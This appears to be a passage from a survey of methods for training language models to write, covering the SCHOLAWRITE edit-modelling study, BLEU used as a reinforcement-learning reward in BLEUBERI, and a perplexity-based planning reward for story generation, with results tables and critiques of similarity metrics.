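Similarity to human writing is no more reliable as a measure of quality here. Le, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *SCHOLAWRITE*, recorded 61,504 edits as ten graduate students wrote five computer science papers. They labelled each edit with one of 15 intentions, such as improving clarity or adding a citation. They then fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to produce the edited text from the previous text and the intention.

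On edits held out from training, the similarity between the model's text and the authors' rose from 0.64 to 0.98, on a score based on the number of changed characters, where 1 means identical. But most single edits change very little, so a model that learned to copy its input almost unchanged would score very well. In one example, a student corrected "expct of studying a LLMs" to "aspect of studying LLMs", a change of five characters.

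The researchers then had the fine-tuned model and its starting model each revise the abstracts of four award-winning papers 100 times in a row. Three graduate students judged the results, and all of them preferred the starting model on every abstract for fluency, coherence and how human its writing process looked. On average, about 16 of the fine-tuned model's 100 edits matched their stated intention, compared with 38 for the starting model. The fine-tuned model once deleted the abstract when its next step was to generate ideas.

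The comparison was slightly unfair. Only the starting model's prompt asked for complete output and warned against nonsense. The fine-tuned model was also always labelled "Model 1", so an early bad impression of it could have carried over. Neither problem seems large enough to explain a unanimous result.

Le and colleagues suggest that the model never learned how one edit leads to the next, because each training example showed a single edit taken from a continuous process. Exposure bias probably made this worse, because during testing the model had to keep editing its own increasingly damaged text.

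### BLEU as a reward

A model can learn from a reference without reproducing it. *BLEUBERI* (Chang, Kim and colleagues, 2025) used BLEU as the reward in GRPO to train models to answer general requests. The model writes eight answers to each request, and the reward for each answer is its overlap with a reference answer.

BLEU is a better guide on this task than its record with captions would suggest. The researchers took 889 requests from Chatbot Arena, a site where users compare two models' answers, and had stronger models write reference answers. With five references, BLEU agreed with the users 74.2% of the time, compared with 75.6% or 77.6% (the paper gives both figures) for a reward model with 27 billion parameters and 65.1% for always choosing the longer answer. Agreement depended heavily on the quality of the references. It was over 72% with one reference from Claude 3.7 Sonnet or GPT-4o,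 but 60.9% with one from a tiny Qwen model, which is worse than choosing by length.

The team trained three models on 5,000 requests and compared BLEU with a learned reward and with SFT on the same references. The table shows average scores on four benchmarks, all graded by an LLM judge.

| Training | Qwen2.5-7B | Qwen2.5-3B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 34.3 | 30.1 | 29.1 |
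| SFT | 40.0 | 32.2 | 33.2 |
| RL with BLEU | 44.6 | 33.8 | 32.2 |
| RL with a reward model | 45.9 | 36.2 | 31.6 |

RL with BLEU beat SFT for both Qwen models but not for Llama, which had already had SFT on 50,000 examples. Chang and colleagues caution that SFT and RL are too different for an entirely fair comparison. The Qwen2.5-7B model trained with BLEU also gave more factual answers than the other two trained versions on two of three question sets, and was about as factual as the reward-model version on the third.

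There is less human evidence, and none of it covers the SFT model. Two of the paper's coauthors compared 120 pairs of answers from the BLEU and reward-model versions of Qwen2.5-7B. One judged the BLEU version at least as good in 67.5% of pairs. The figure for the other was 52.5%, so that rater preferred the reward-model version almost half the time.

Several things probably help BLEU here. The reward only has to rank the model's own attempts, so training doesn't force the model to copy unfamiliar wording token by token. Good references also contain much of what a correct answer needs. When a user asked for the world's population in 2000 in Ukrainian and English, the better answer and the reference both had the two language headings and the figure of 6.1 billion. And the starting models often failed to follow instructions at all, which even a crude measure can detect.

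That last advantage should shrink as a model improves. Stiennon and colleagues found that ROUGE could no longer distinguish the better of two good summaries, and Google's translation systems scored higher on BLEU without visibly improving in quality. Chang and colleagues report that BLEU does poorly on mathematics, where two correct answers can look quite different.

### Plans that make the author's next chapter more likely

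Gurung and Lapata (2025), in *Learning to Reason for Long-Form Story Generation*, turned the likelihood of an author's text, the same quantity SFT maximises, into a reward for planning. A 7-billion-parameter Qwen model reads a summary of a novel so far, the previous chapter, notes on the characters and a short synopsis of what comes next. It then writes a detailed plan for the next chapter. A frozen copy of the model measures how much the plan helps it predict the chapter that the author really wrote:

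improvement = 100 × [1 − (perplexity with the plan ÷ perplexity without it)]

A plan that lowers perplexity from 20 to 19.6, a 2% improvement, earns the full reward of 1. Smaller improvements earn 0.9 or 0.5, and those below 0.05% earn nothing. Before training, the plans made the author's chapter slightly harder to predict on average. At test time, the frozen copy writes a new chapter from the plan.

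The training set had 1,004 chapters from 22 recent books. People who work in creative writing compared chapters from four systems, with 20 comparisons for each pair. They would prefer the RL version an estimated 90.0% of the time over a model trained by SFT on the chapters, 76.5% over the starting model and 64.7% over the starting model with untrained plans. With so few comparisons, the 64.7% result could easily be due to chance. The SFT model would beat its starting model an estimated 15.0% of the time, even after the researchers had cut its most obvious repetitions. Gurung and Lapata blame overfitting and think more data would help. ROUGE-L was between 0.09 and 0.11 for all four systems, so overlap with the reference text hardly distinguished chapters that readers found very different.

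The likelihood of the author's chapter works better here as an RL reward than as an SFT objective because SFT changes the writer, which can then pick up stock phrases and lose fluency. In the RL version, the writer is frozen, so the planner can increase the reward only by providing useful information about the chapter, such as how a character will react to bad news.

The reward is still a proxy, and *Lightweight Latent Reasoning for Narrative Tasks* (2025), which reuses it, describes it as one. A plan could raise the likelihood of the author's chapter by guessing the author's favourite words, and the improvement in likelihood correlated at only 0.33 with readers' preferences. But in early tests, readers almost always preferred the authors' own chapters to any model's, so a plan that moved the story even slightly towards the original was likely to improve it.
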